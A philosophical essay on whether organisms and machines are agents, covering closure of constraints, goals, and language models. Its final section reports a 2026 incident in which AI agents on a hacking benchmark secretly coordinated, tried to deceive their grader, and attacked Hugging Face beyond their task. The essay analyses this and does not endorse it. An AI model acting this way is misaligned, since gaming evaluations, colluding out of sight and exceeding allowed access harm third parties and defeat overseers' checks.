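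Individuality requires slightly more than closure. If we put the parts of two separate bacteria into one set, every part still depends on another and supports another. But no part of either bacterium depends on the other, so we naturally count two individuals. The count is less clear when organisms live inside one another or depend on one another to live, and Mossio and Bich allow that a symbiosis or even an ecosystem might be closed and have purposes.

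According to a 2024 review by the philosopher Lenny Moss, Louis Virenque and Matteo Mossio define agency more compactly, as the part of a closed organisation that governs its interactions with its surroundings. The bacterium's motors and transporters would therefore belong to its agency, while the enzymes that repair its DNA would not. The goal of all this activity is the organisation's continued existence.

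Virenque and Mossio also answer Di Paolo's 2005 objection that a system could produce itself in steady conditions but be helpless as soon as they changed. They reply that living things are adaptive, which means they can shift to a new organisation to survive. Moss finds this inconsistent, because if an organism's purpose is to preserve its organisation, changing that organisation looks like a failure. He thinks defenders of the account get round the problem by "etymological fiat", splitting the word "autonomy" into "auto-nomy", or making one's own norms, when they should be describing a mechanism.

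For *E. coli*, at least, the switch from glucose to lactose is such a mechanism. It changes the cell's set of enzymes, but the cell's parts still depend on one another. Defenders can therefore say that an organism preserves closure, whichever parts realise it at the time. They then have to say how much can change before the original organism no longer exists. A caterpillar survives being rebuilt into a butterfly, but a dead mouse doesn't survive as the colony of bacteria that feeds on it. They could answer that the organisation must never lapse along the way, but that is an extra condition.

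### Separating autonomy from agency

Some defenders treat every living thing as an agent. López-Díaz and Gershenson think that this runs together four properties:

- **Autonomy** is the ability to regenerate one's own constraints while taking in matter and energy.
- **Goal-directedness** is a bias towards states in which the system can survive.
- **Agency** is the ability to adjust one's dealings with the environment in anticipation of what may happen.
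- **Open-endedness** is the ability to change what one can sense, what one can do and what counts as doing well. People do this when they invent thermometers and medicines and start treating slight fevers.

By this standard, a cell that only repaired itself would be autonomous and perhaps goal-directed, but not an agent. *E. coli* probably is an agent. In 2009, Amir Mitchell and colleagues reported that lactose switches on some of its genes for digesting maltose, a sugar it normally meets later on its way through the gut. Bacteria that evolved in a laboratory with lactose but no maltose afterwards largely lost this response. The response is a simple form of anticipation, though it seems to have evolved by natural selection rather than being learned by each bacterium.

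López-Díaz and Gershenson build their scheme by drawing diagrams of which parts of a system help produce which others, then deleting connections. One system ranks above another if it has all of the other's connections and some more. If each has a connection that the other lacks, neither ranks higher. They don't intend the ranking as a history of evolution or a scale from worse to better.

They also add time to the diagrams, because constraints act, decay and regenerate at different speeds. They argue that a self-producing system is implicitly anticipatory once its processes unfold over time. This doesn't seem to follow, because a cell could replace its membrane before it bursts by making new molecules at a steady rate, without anticipating anything. Their separation of the four properties is useful even without this argument, because it lets biologists test directly for anticipation rather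 than assume it in every living thing.

### The charge of disguised vitalism

López-Díaz and Gershenson also warn that some theories of self-production, including Maturana and Varela's, risk "descriptive vitalism". By this they mean treating agency as a basic feature of life without explaining how it could emerge from simpler matter. Vitalism is associated with people such as Georg Ernst Stahl, who popularised phlogiston and believed that an "anima" directs the living body.

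This criticism is unfair to closure of constraints, which involves no forces beyond those of ordinary chemistry. Biologists can test each connection by interfering with it. The disinfectant triclosan, for example, blocks an enzyme that *E. coli* needs to make its membrane, and the bacterium stops growing. Barandiaran's protocell shows what a stage between chemistry and life might look like, although nobody has yet built a fully autonomous cell from scratch. Denis Walsh calls his approach "methodological vitalism", but he means only that organisms should have a role in explanations. López-Díaz and Gershenson don't object to that.

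The charge has more force against claims that the whole organism acts on its own parts. Mossio and Moreno avoid such claims, arguing that closure is a new kind of causal arrangement but that accepting it doesn't commit anyone to them. Barandiaran goes further and compares an organisation to a sieve. To predict which grains of flour will pass, you need to know the size of the holes, not the position of every grain, and he thinks that an organism selects among the small fluctuations inside it in a similar way. But a sieve is a separate object from the flour, whereas Barandiaran says that an organisation is nothing more than all its parts and the relations between them. "Selection by the whole" must therefore consist of parts acting on other parts, which DiFrisco and Gawne could accept.

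### From keeping going to doing well

If closure needs no vital force, the main difficulty is the step that Jonas took from survival to goals. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. A living thing exists only as long as its own activity maintains it.
2. So some of its activities help it to go on existing and others don't.
3. So its continued existence is its goal, and it ought to do what helps.

The claim that organisms exist only through their own activity is true of a growing bacterium but not of everything alive. Some bacteria form spores, which can last for years with almost no chemical activity. A defender of the claim can reply that a spore is the product of earlier activity and isn't an agent until it germinates.

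The larger problem is that an activity can help something to exist without being what that thing ought to do. The protocell's cycle must run 100 times a minute if the protocell is to survive. But a candle's wax must also turn to vapour if the candle is to stay alight, and nobody thinks the wax has failed to do what it ought to when the candle goes out. "Must" here only states what is necessary for a result, and this can be stated for any result, including starvation, since a bacterium must stop swimming if it is to starve.

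Defenders answer that survival has a special status among the results of a bacterium's activity. Mossio and Bich argue that biological systems have purposes because the effects of their activity help to maintain the conditions for that activity. The bacterium's motors exist today partly because swimming supplied the food for building them, whereas starvation doesn't explain the presence of any of its parts in this way. This is a good reason to treat survival as the bacterium's own standard rather than an observer's. The argument also excludes by-products, such as the waste that a bacterium living on sugar can't avoid producing. The waste doesn't help to produce any of the bacterium's parts, so it is not one of the bacterium's goals.

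Fulda objects that the standard doesn't match the goals that biologists recognise. An animal that fails to catch an insect, or to cool itself slightly, has failed at something but doesn't die. If goals are conditions for existing, he argues, success and failure become all-or-nothing. His argument seems right about activities that are strictly necessary for survival, but defenders can speak of activities that *contribute* to it. They can draw on Di Paolo's idea of adaptivity, that an organism can regulate itself according to whether it is getting closer to the limits of what it can survive. A person at 39 degrees is nearer to a fatal temperature than a person at 37, so cooling down is already a success.

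The organisational account also has trouble with failed actions. If an action is by definition an interaction that helps to maintain the organism, a bacterium swimming towards a useless chemical is not acting, so its swimming cannot count as a failed action. The natural repair is to judge the mechanism by what it usually contributes. The bacterium's steering mechanism usually finds food, so its function is to find food even when it fails. But defenders of this repair must specify which circumstances "usually" covers. Those who base function on natural selection can appeal to the circumstances in which the mechanism evolved. The organisational account has no equally clear answer for a bacterium that has spent its whole life among useless chemicals.

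The argument supports the modest conclusion that an organism's way of existing provides a standard by which its activities can succeed or fail. In most of the debate, the word "norm" requires no more than this. It doesn't follow that the bacterium has a reason to go on living, or that anybody would wrong it by killing it.

### Organisms that die reproducing

Reproduction makes even the modest standard look doubtful. If an organism's only goal is its own continued existence, its most strenuous efforts are often not goal-directed. Pacific salmon swim upstream, spawn and die, and mating kills male *Antechinus*. The adult mayflies that lay eggs on cars have no working mouths, so nothing they do as adults can keep them alive for long.

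In 2011 Cristian Saborido, Mossio and Moreno replied that a self-maintaining organisation can include more than one organism. In their view, parent and offspring are stages of a single organisation that continues through reproduction, so a salmon's journey upstream helps to maintain that organisation. Kant had already said that one way a tree produces itself is by producing other trees.

The reply explains the salmon's behaviour as serving its lineage, a larger organisation of which the salmon is a temporary part, much as a white blood cell serves the body when it engulfs bacteria. Most biologists would find it strange to call the lineage the agent. But if the salmon is still the agent, its goals no longer come only from its own need to exist. Since the lineage lasts only if salmon leave descendants, the account will often identify the same goals as one based on natural selection, though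 the two still differ about organisms without ancestors.

People pose a similar difficulty, because they go on hunger strike and give kidneys to strangers. Moss asks how creatures whose purpose is "looking out for number one" ever came to care about anything else. Barandiaran allows for goals that don't come from metabolism. He and his colleagues have suggested that an animal's habits can also form a network that lasts only if the animal keeps exercising it. On that view, a person can have goals that come from a way of life rather than from hunger. This extension is plausible, but it weakens the case for denying goals to every machine, because a network of habits doesn't have to consist of living cells.

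### Whether the goals explain anything

Even if the bacterium does have a goal of its own, Fulda argues, the organisational account gives biologists no reason to mention that goal. He thinks a scientific theory of agency should show how agency fits into the physical world without presupposing it, and show that some explanations require it.

The organisational account places agency in the physical world by describing closure in purely causal terms. But saying that swimming towards sugar keeps the bacterium alive only states one effect of swimming. It doesn't tell us that the bacterium would have swum elsewhere if the sugar had been elsewhere, which is the kind of information a teleological explanation provides. Fulda thinks that once biologists have described all the causes and effects, calling one of the effects a goal adds nothing.

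Walsh's ecological account has the opposite strengths. It begins with behaviour and uses three linked concepts. A goal is a state that an organism reliably reaches by selecting suitable responses. The organism's repertoire is the range of responses it can select from. An affordance is a feature of its situation that helps or hinders it in reaching the goal. Glucose, for example, is an opportunity for food only if there is an organism that can digest it. Fulda concludes that, on this account, a bacterium's agency is a property of the bacterium and its surroundings together, not of its internal chemistry.

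Walsh doesn't define these concepts in terms of anything simpler. He treats agency as irreducible because, as Gambarotto and Nahas quote him, organisms need an "agent theory", unlike the "object theories" found in most of science. The ecological account explains why the bacterium would have turned if the sugar had moved, but not how its machinery produces the turn. It therefore gives no firm boundary between systems that have goals and systems that don't. This leads to Fulda's dilemma: either biologists know where agency fits among causes but goals explain nothing, or goals explain behaviour but nobody has said what in the physical world makes them possible.

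Barandiaran would deny that one has to choose. He quotes Walsh approvingly on how an organism's means depend on its goals, and adds that its metabolic organisation sustains this dependence. That is only partly true of *E. coli*. If the sugar had been elsewhere, the bacterium would have turned towards it, because particular proteins compare the present concentration with the recent one and control the motors accordingly. A swimming robot with a similar circuit would turn too. Closure explains where the proteins come from and why finding sugar matters to the bacterium, but it doesn't explain the steering.

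Fulda's own solution is for scientists to first identify agency by its pattern of behaviour, using Walsh's concepts, and then look for the kinds of organisation that produce it, one of which is closure of constraints. He compares this with the study of viscosity, a fluid's resistance to flowing. Honey, water and milk are all viscous, although they consist of different molecules. Friction between molecules explains why each resists flowing, but physicists don't define viscosity by listing molecules. By contrast, they define oxygen by its structure, as the element with eight protons in its nucleus. Fulda thinks that defenders of the organisational account have treated agency like oxygen, when they should have identified it by behaviour, like viscosity.

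The comparison is helpful, but agency has some way to go before it matches viscosity. For a simple fluid,

stress = viscosity × rate of shear

where the stress is the sideways force on each unit of area, and the rate of shear is how quickly the fluid's speed changes from one layer to the next. Anyone can measure the stress and the rate of shear and calculate the viscosity. Nobody has an equation like this that relates goals, repertoires and affordances. Without one, it is hard to show that the pattern is the same in bacteria and cheetahs and not merely similar.

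Fulda's solution also removes the organisational account's most distinctive claim, that agency requires closure. If closure is only one way of producing agency, a system without closure could still be an agent, just as a fluid can be viscous without being honey. Fulda restricts agency to systems with intrinsic goals, but in the two-stage theory these goals belong to the pattern of behaviour and need not come from self-production. A defender of functional equivalence could accept almost all of this. Anyone who wants to keep closure in the definition of agency has to reject the comparison with viscosity and rely on the argument about norms.

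### An argument from McDowell

A more radical objection is that no causal account could ever say what agency is, however well it described organisms. It draws on the philosopher John McDowell, who argued in *Mind and World* (1994) that explaining something by laws of nature is very different from placing it in the "space of reasons", where people ask what justifies what. Applied to agency, the argument is:

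1. If something acts, there is a question of whether it acted as it should.
2. Causal descriptions say what happened and what would have happened otherwise.
3. Nobody can deduce what should have happened from such a description.
4. So no causal description can say what agency is.

Biologists might discover what agency consists in even if nobody can deduce norms from causes. Chemists discovered that water is H₂O, though nobody could have deduced this by thinking about the meaning of the word "water". The objector can reply that water never involved any norms, so the step from causes to norms is harder than the step from molecules to water. That is fair, and it would make the discovery surprising, but it doesn't show that the discovery is impossible.

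The argument is also much stronger against attempts to explain human reasons by self-maintenance than against claims about bacteria. McDowell's space of reasons is for creatures who can ask for and give reasons, and he thought that other animals respond to biological needs without entering it. A bacterium could still succeed or fail by the modest standard of what keeps it going. But when a woman gives a kidney to a stranger, we can't tell from her need to maintain herself whether she had a good reason.

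## Whether a machine could have the organisation of a living thing

No present AI system builds or repairs its own parts, so none is an agent on the organisational account. Some defenders of the account add that no machine ever could be. Jaeger (2023) makes both claims in the subtitle of *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*: artificial "agents" "are not (and won't be) proper agents". The second claim is much stronger and needs a separate argument, because someone could accept that today's systems lack the organisation and still expect engineers to build it.

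### Language models and the three conditions

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) tested language models such as ChatGPT against three conditions for agency that Barandiaran and his colleagues set out in 2009: being an individual, acting by one's own norms, and being the source of one's actions. They found that the models fail the first two and partly fail the third.

Unlike a bacterium, which makes itself through its own activity, a language model makes text. Engineers set the model's internal numbers, or weights, during training, and answering questions does not change them. Barandiaran and Almendros add that it is hard even to say what the individual would be. It could be the text passing through the model, the operations that transform the text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever program it runs.

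On norms, they point out that nothing happens to a model when it gets an answer wrong. Its training reduced a numerical measure of error that engineers chose, and its survival never depended on that measure. They also argue that the model has no standard of its own, since it can find mistakes in an earlier answer but does so only when asked. They call its output "purpose-structured" because human purposes shaped the text it learned from, but they deny that the model itself has purposes.

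Barandiaran and Almendros reach a more mixed verdict on the source of action. A model does nothing until it receives a prompt, and they compare what it does next to rolling downhill towards its output. But each word it produces becomes part of the input for the next, so it partly reshapes the slope as it goes. Engineers can strengthen this effect by adding stored memory, planning, self-checking, tools, or other models to work with. Barandiaran and Almendros compare the basic model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs he leaves for himself. The comparison is a little generous to the model, because the man in the film already wants something before he writes his first note.

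### Tools, memory and long unattended runs

These verdicts concern models from 2023 and early 2024, which tended to break down on long tasks. Barandiaran and Almendros imagine one baking a cake with 98% accuracy and putting a mixture of eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge. If each step goes right 98% of the time and nobody corrects mistakes, a 50-step task succeeds only about 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰). AI systems can now work on programming tasks for hours without supervision, so this doubt about their performance is out of date. But the conditions for agency do not concern performance, so each verdict still needs checking separately.

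The evidence about norms has weakened most. Newer models write out their working at length before they answer, and they often correct errors unprompted. A model that writes a program, tests it and fixes the fault when the test fails is applying some standard. But the condition concerns the source of the standard, which here is the user's request and the company's training. The verdict therefore still holds, but the models' behaviour no longer supports it.

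Long runs matter more for the third condition, that the system be the source of its actions. A person may give one instruction and leave, after which the system issues hundreds of commands. What it does in the third hour depends largely on files it wrote in the first two. If being the source of an action distinguishes jumping from being blown over by the wind, this system meets the condition. Barandiaran and Almendros could still deny this by requiring a source to act on its own norms, but then the third condition would add nothing to the second.

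Memory is relevant to whether a machine counts as an individual. Some systems keep notes from one task and read them at the start of the next, so what they do now affects what they do later. But the notes don't produce the program that reads them, and they remain intact if the system stops running.

A harder case would be a program that earned money online to rent its own servers, and that the hosting company would delete if the money ran out. Its continued existence would depend on what it did. Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, give a reason to think this isn't enough for agency. They deny that viruses are agents, because a virus gets copied only by using a host cell's machinery. The program would similarly depend on chip factories and technicians. A tapeworm also depends on a host, but it builds its own body out of what it absorbs, whereas the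 program wouldn't build any of its own hardware.

### Jaeger's three contrasts

For the stronger claim, that no algorithm could be an agent, Jaeger relies on three differences between organisms and computer programs:

1. Organisms make themselves and so have goals of their own, whereas people set the goals of every program.
2. In an organism, software and hardware are inseparable, whereas computer engineers keep them as separate as possible.
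3. Organisms live in a world where most problems are ill-defined, whereas a program deals only with problems that somebody has already put into a formal shape.

He concludes that putting a program inside a robot wouldn't help, and that the chance of a language model ever achieving agency is "almost infinitesimally small".

Jaeger supports the first contrast by arguing that a program always acts on somebody's behalf. Even a language model has a task, continuing text, that it didn't choose. This describes present systems well enough, but it applies to all possible programs only if no program could make itself. Jaeger concedes that algorithms can emulate self-production. The mathematician John von Neumann designed a pattern in a grid of cells that builds copies of itself. In the 1990s Walter Fontana and Leo Buss let small programs act on one another to produce new programs. Programs that copied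 themselves soon took over, but when Fontana and Buss banned copying, groups appeared whose members kept regenerating one another.

Jaeger replies that any such simulation must be incomplete, citing mathematical arguments that began with Robert Rosen. Even sympathisers disagree about these arguments, so they can't support a claim about every future machine. In 2009 Matteo Mossio, a leading defender of the organisational account, worked with Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart to express Rosen's kind of closure in the lambda calculus, a standard formalism for computation. Other followers of Rosen rejected the result.

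The second contrast is easier to see in a cell. The DNA specifies enzymes, and some of those enzymes read the DNA. The enzymes work only if they fold into the right shape, which requires chemical conditions that the whole cell maintains and the DNA doesn't specify. A laptop's programs, by comparison, had no part in making the laptop, and anyone can copy them to a different one.

This contrast is less strict in biology than Jaeger suggests. In 2007 researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute moved the entire genome of one species of bacterium into a cell of a related species, and the cell's descendants had the donor's characteristics. Bongard and Levin (2021), in *Living Things Are Not (20th Century) Machines*, describe something similar in flatworms, which can regrow their heads. A pattern of voltages across the worm's cells helps determine what grows back. When experimenters altered this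 pattern, the worms regrew with two heads and did so again after later injuries, although their DNA hadn't changed. Bongard and Levin take this to mean that the worm's cells use stored data that an experimenter can edit separately from the machinery.

Jaeger could reply that the transplanted genome still needed a living cell, and a closely related one. That is right, and a real difference remains, because cells, unlike computers, make the machinery that reads their instructions. But a larger system might do this too, if a program controlled mines, chip factories and repair robots and used them to replace every machine it depended on, including its own computers. The program would still be easy to copy, but the whole system would make itself. Jaeger considers whether an algorithm could generate its own hardware and lists the obstacles, among them that nobody has materials flexible enough.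 This is a good reason to expect a long wait. He also predicts that artificial general intelligence, if it ever comes, will come from a biological laboratory, so he does not rule out that someone could build it.

For his third contrast, Jaeger borrows the terms "small world" and "large world" from the statistician Leonard Savage. In a small world, such as chess, all the possibilities are listed in advance. An organism lives in a large world, where there is no such list and information is scarce and often misleading, so it has to work out which features of its situation matter. Jaeger argues that a program can't do this by searching, because it would first have to decide where to search, which is another problem of the same kind.

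Jaeger says that even a bacterium solves the problem, because it has evolved mechanisms that distinguish nutrients from toxins, but this example counts against him. *E. coli* steers with five main kinds of receptor, and a chemical that affects none of them doesn't affect its steering. If a fixed mechanism produced by evolution is enough for coping with a large world, it isn't clear why one produced by training couldn't be. A robot's camera also produces only numbers in a fixed format, but the street in front of it is as ill-defined for the robot as it is for a person. And people often get useful answers from language models to requests such as "make this letter friendlier", for which nobody has defined a correct result.

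Jaeger has one more reply, which is that nothing is relevant *to* a program, because a program has no life to lose. That may be true, but then the third contrast depends on the first and gives no independent reason to deny that programs can be agents.

### Whether the material matters

Soto and Sonnenschein go further than Jaeger and tie agency to what organisms are made of and where they come from. They argue that function in organisms is inseparable from particular materials such as DNA, proteins and membranes, whereas a hammer can be wood or steel as long as it drives nails. They call this the "radical materiality" of life. They also argue that organisms are historical, because every organism comes from an earlier one, while a flame can start spontaneously. They conclude that machines are unlikely to develop agency, and that any agency we seem to find in a machine belongs to its makers.

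The argument from history rules out too much. If only the offspring of organisms can be agents, the first cells weren't agents, and it is hard to see how merely having parents made their descendants agents. History does explain how such intricate organisation came to exist, so it is a good reason to doubt that engineers will produce it quickly.

The link to particular materials is also looser than Soto and Sonnenschein suggest. In 2011 Philippe Marlière and colleagues reported that they had evolved a strain of *E. coli* that used chlorouracil in its DNA in place of thymine, one of the four standard bases. Chlorouracil is chemically very similar to thymine, so the experiment provides little evidence about silicon, but it does show that at least one supposedly essential ingredient was replaceable. If life's materials matter because few others could do the same jobs, that is a practical limit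 on which materials people could build with.

Jaeger disagrees with Soto and Sonnenschein on this point because he thinks organisation matters, not composition. Closure is defined without reference to carbon or proteins, which supports his view. If somebody could pair each constraint in a bacterium with one in a machine, so that every dependence between the bacterium's parts matched one between the machine's parts, both would have closure.

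The organisational account is then a demanding form of functional equivalence. Its defenders can admit this and still distinguish it from most functionalist lists, which concern how a system handles information and chooses what to do. Closure concerns how the system's parts come to exist, so a machine could match a bacterium on everything in those lists without making any of its own parts. But the defenders cannot conclude from closure, without further argument, that no machine could be an agent.

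### Simulated self-production

Suppose a programmer simulates Barandiaran's protocell, a model cell whose three reactions turn food into more of the cell's chemicals and membrane. The program keeps a count of each kind of molecule and updates the counts at every step. When the food runs low, the membrane count drops to zero and the simulated cell dies. The main question in the dispute about artificial life in computers is whether anything really maintained itself before that point.

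Bongard and Levin leave open whether simulating a machine differs from producing one. They give the example of a virtual machine, which is software that imitates a different computer and can run that computer's programs. The answer probably varies from case to case, since a simulated pocket calculator really does add but a simulated heart pumps no blood. Self-production is like pumping if it means making physical parts, but like addition if it means maintaining a certain pattern of dependence.

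Montévil and Mossio's definition of closure supports the comparison with pumping. The computer's processor physically channels the changes in the simulated protocell. The simulated enzymes don't produce or repair the processor, and it keeps working after the membrane count reaches zero. So the main constraint on these changes lies outside the supposedly closed set.

A believer in digital life can answer that bacteria don't produce the laws of chemistry either. For the simulated protocell, the program's rules are its chemistry, and it maintains itself within them. This answer treats the processor as part of the simulated cell's universe, but unlike the laws of chemistry, the processor wears out and technicians have to replace it. So it seems that a simulated cell doesn't literally produce itself. Someone who thinks that only the pattern matters for having goals can accept this, but they then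 need an argument for ignoring the physical layer other than the comparison with the laws of nature.

In *On the possibility of deep alignment*, the philosopher Alex Kiefer (2025) offers a physical reason for doubting that simulated agents are real agents. He argues that a digital computer works by suppressing small fluctuations. A voltage slightly above its proper level still counts as a 1, and if such variations got through, the program would fail. In living things, he thinks, fluctuations help to drive behaviour. He compares life to a fire, which people can start with a spark and well-placed logs but then spreads through its own energy. In his view, a real agent would need hardware whose physics directly drives its thinking, so its software could not outlast that hardware.

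Cells suppress fluctuations too. The enzymes that copy DNA also correct copying errors, and together with other repair systems they keep the error rate to roughly one in a billion letters. So the contrast with digital computers is partly a matter of degree. Even if Kiefer is right, his argument rules out only agents that run on digital computers. He mentions attempts to build other machines, with hardware that computes using its own noise.

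### Attempts to build self-producing systems

For decades, researchers in artificial life have been trying to build systems with some of the organisation of living things. Baltieri and colleagues divide the field into soft (simulations), hard (robots) and wet (chemistry) artificial life.

In 1974 Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe published one of the earliest simulations to illustrate autopoiesis. On a grid, a catalyst turns particles of raw material into links, which join into a chain around the catalyst. Links decay at random, and when one leaves a gap in the chain, a spare link from inside drifts over and fills it. In 1997 Barry McMullin and Varela found that the article had left out a rule used in the original program. Without it, spare links tended to bond to one another before they could reach a gap. Even with that rule, the model lacks closure, because nothing in it produces or repairs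 the catalyst.

Simpler patterns can also persist. In the Game of Life, a "glider" of five live cells returns to its original shape every four steps, one square further along the diagonal. Baltieri and colleagues report that Randall Beer used gliders to give some features of autopoiesis an exact mathematical form. But a glider can't steer around obstacles, and a single stray live cell in its path can destroy it. In 2024 Gautier Hamon and colleagues searched for rules that produce moving patterns in Lenia, a smoother relative of the Game of Life, and found some patterns that could get past obstacles and keep their shape. These come much closer to regulating their interactions with their surroundings, but they are still patterns in a computer, so the doubts about simulated self-production apply to them.

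Chemists can avoid those doubts. In 2007 Martin Hanczyc and colleagues described oil droplets that swim through alkaline water. An ingredient of the oil reacts with the water to make a soap-like substance, and the resulting differences in surface tension push the droplet along. Droplets like these can follow a chemical gradient, which makes them look a lot like bacteria. But a droplet stops once the ingredient runs out, because no part of the droplet makes more of it and swimming doesn't bring in any.

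Protocells come closer to making themselves. In 2001 Pier Luigi Luisi's group worked with tiny fatty bubbles in which one reaction produced new membrane molecules while another destroyed them. The group could make the bubbles multiply, hold steady or disappear by changing the balance between the two reactions. This is a simple form of self-maintenance, since the existing membrane speeds up the production of more. But the bubbles couldn't adjust the balance themselves, so they lacked the regulation that agency requires. In 2011 Kensuke Kurihara and colleagues made bubbles that grew and divided after the DNA inside them had multiplied. The experimenters had to supply the enzyme that copied the DNA, add membrane ingredients, and heat and cool the mixture to drive the copying.

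Xenobots are made from cells that are already alive. Bongard and Levin describe how they and their colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to test thousands of simulated bodies made of frog skin and heart muscle cells, and to keep the shapes that moved fastest. The researchers then built the best designs by microsurgery with cells from frog embryos. The resulting xenobots crawled about in a dish, although they had no brain and their frog DNA was unmodified.

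Each frog cell in a xenobot maintains itself, but the xenobot as a whole does so only partly. It can close a wound, but it can't eat. It lives for about a week on the yolk stored in its cells, so moving around contributes nothing to its upkeep. In 2021 the team reported that some xenobots pushed loose frog cells into piles, which developed into new xenobots. This continued only while the experimenters kept adding loose cells. Kiefer compares making a xenobot to lighting a fire, because the builder arranges cells that were already alive.

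Bongard and Levin use such cases to argue that the contrast between organism and machine is out of date. Large neural networks lack the features that people used to attribute to machines. They aren't predictable, humans don't design them in detail, and engineers can't understand them one part at a time. Algorithms can now also evolve designs that no engineer thought of. Bongard and Levin accept that some differences remain for now. In an organism, cells and organs each pursue their own ends and compensate for one another's failures, and engineers rarely build machines that way.

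Bongard and Levin are right about these old contrasts, but few defenders of the organisational account rely much on predictability. The account depends on self-production, and a network that nobody can predict still doesn't build itself. Bongard and Levin also redefine a machine as roughly any designed or evolved system that extends an agent's power to change the world, and they include domesticated animals. On that definition some machines are certainly agents, since a sheepdog is both, but this doesn't settle whether a computer could be an agent.

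### Habits in place of metabolism

All these projects try to copy the organisation of a cell. Moreno and Etxeberria (2005), in *Agency in Natural and Artificial Systems*, also ask whether agency could rest on different organising principles. In a bacterium, they say, acting and self-building are two aspects of one process, because swimming uses the same kind of chemistry as growth. In larger mobile animals, a specialised system for sensing and moving has its own organisation but still depends on the body to keep it alive.

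This partial separation suggests that behaviour could have a self-maintaining organisation of its own. Aguilera (2016) explores this idea in *Interaction Dynamics and Autonomy in Cognitive Systems*, using models in which autonomy lies in how a system interacts with its surroundings rather than in how it makes its parts. In people, that organisation would be the network of habits that Barandiaran describes. Barandiaran and Almendros give the example of a philosopher whose struggle to get a sentence right helps to maintain the habits and projects that make her a philosopher.

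To qualify in this way, a machine would need similar habits, which grow stronger with use and fade without it, and exercising one would have to create occasions for exercising others. Ordinary use of a language model doesn't change its weights, so the model forms no habits in this sense. Engineers could build a system that keeps retraining itself on its own activity and gradually loses whatever it doesn't practise. Barandiaran and Almendros allow for this possibility when they say that a genuine "digital agency" may still be open for discovery.

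In *Self-Concern Across Scales*, Sims (2022) proposes starting with the body instead, by giving robots "self-concern", a tendency to bring about states in which they can go on maintaining themselves. Some robot vacuum cleaners already return to their chargers when their batteries run low, but a flat battery does them little damage, and somebody can plug them in later. An engineer could make power loss more harmful by having the robot erase its memory when the power fails. Critics would probably call this danger staged, because the engineer could just as easily remove it, whereas nobody can switch off a bacterium's tendency to decay.

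That objection has some force against the erased memory, but less against habits. If a network of habits really faded without exercise, its survival would depend on its own activity, no matter who had arranged for it to fade. We still don't know whether habits alone are enough. Every animal with habits also has a metabolism, so studying animals can't easily show which of the two gives them goals.

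## What the three views imply for present AI systems

On the organisational account, no present AI system has goals of its own. Yet in July 2026, AI systems spent days breaking into another company's computers without being told to. The main sources on the incident are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Both reports use "agent" to mean a single run of a model working on a task, so their use of the word is not evidence for or against these systems having agency.

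### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. Its test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, and in each one a model must attack a piece of software and retrieve a secret string called a flag. There were 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved, and some of these were impossible. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without internet access.

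Some agents that were stuck on their tasks found a way to leave messages for one another. About 1,200 eventually joined in and sent over 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But some had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that the grader would also check how they had obtained each flag. Many agents then looked for ways to deceive the grader. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, most of them to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

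METR concluded that the attack seemed "primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", more than by stealing answers. OpenAI instead calls attempts to look up solutions online "a primary driver". The evidence is consistent with both descriptions. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour, METR found that 97 were interested in the grader and 89 in solutions or records of other attempts. The grader was the main motive for about 60, and solutions or records for about 30. These figures are rough because AI models assigned the motives from the agents' written reasoning and METR had no time to check the results closely. METR also thinks the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

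In July, Fortune (2026) suggested that the models may not have considered their work cheating. METR later found that agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One agent noted that the attack was out of scope, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part.

### Three accounts of what motivated the agents

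The three views would restate METR's finding roughly as follows.

| View | What "motivated" the agents | What this leads us to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminativism, in its global form | Nothing did. Training had strengthened outputs that raised scores, and the models produced similar outputs in a new setting | Different training will change the behaviour |
| Functional equivalence | They wanted to pass, believed that the grader would catch them, and attacked Hugging Face to find out how it worked | Agents that learn there is no check will submit the flag and stop |
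| Organisational account | They had no motives of their own. They followed standards that came from people, and nothing was at stake for them | They won't protect themselves for their own sake |

An eliminativist can use much of OpenAI's explanation of the incident. During one training run that contributed to the main model involved, the model increasingly searched for hidden files and grading code, and the training reinforced this. OpenAI also believes that the unauthorised messaging came from training in which agents worked together. Like DiFrisco and Gawne's appeal to natural selection, this explanation accounts for present behaviour by what succeeded in the past, and engineers can use it to identify what to change.

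But the explanation from training history leaves out the agents' mistake about the grader. They could not have been responding to the check itself, because it didn't exist, just as a cat waiting at an empty hole can't be responding to a mouse. Something inside them must have represented the check. That representation explains why agents that already had the right answer kept working for days, which their training history alone does not. An eliminativist could add the representation to the explanation, but it would then have the same explanatory role as a belief, whatever it was called.

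Functional equivalence easily explains the mistake, and an experimenter could test its prediction by telling some agents how the grader really worked. The incident itself offers a little evidence. One coordinating agent hoped that Hugging Face's systems would lead to the software it was supposed to attack, and it assigned other agents to look for a connection. When they found none, it seemed to lose interest, as we would expect if it valued those systems only as a means of reaching the software. However, METR notes that the agent's record stops soon afterwards, so its run may simply have ended.

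The functionalist's restatement makes the agents look more rational than they were. METR found that they often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and just hoped to find something interesting. Some gave up their own chance of passing so that other agents could learn from the result. It is therefore unclear whether the goals belonged to individual agents or to the group. OpenAI says the group was "not a perfectly coherent intelligence", since its members sometimes obstructed one another.

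The sacrifices fit the organisational account quite well. One agent that had used little of its allotted effort agreed to end its run for an experiment, reasoning that its utility might already be close to zero. It considered its chance of passing rather than its survival. This is weak evidence, because living things such as salmon also die for the sake of something else.

Under the organisational account, it is harder to say whose goal the attack served. An AI system's goals are supposed to belong to its designers and users, but nobody at OpenAI wanted the agents to deceive the grader or attack Hugging Face. A defender of the account can reasonably trace the behaviour to the scores that engineers chose to reward, but an "extrinsic" goal is then one that results from what people did, whether or not anybody set it. Knowing what people wanted would not have helped anyone predict the agents'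 next move.

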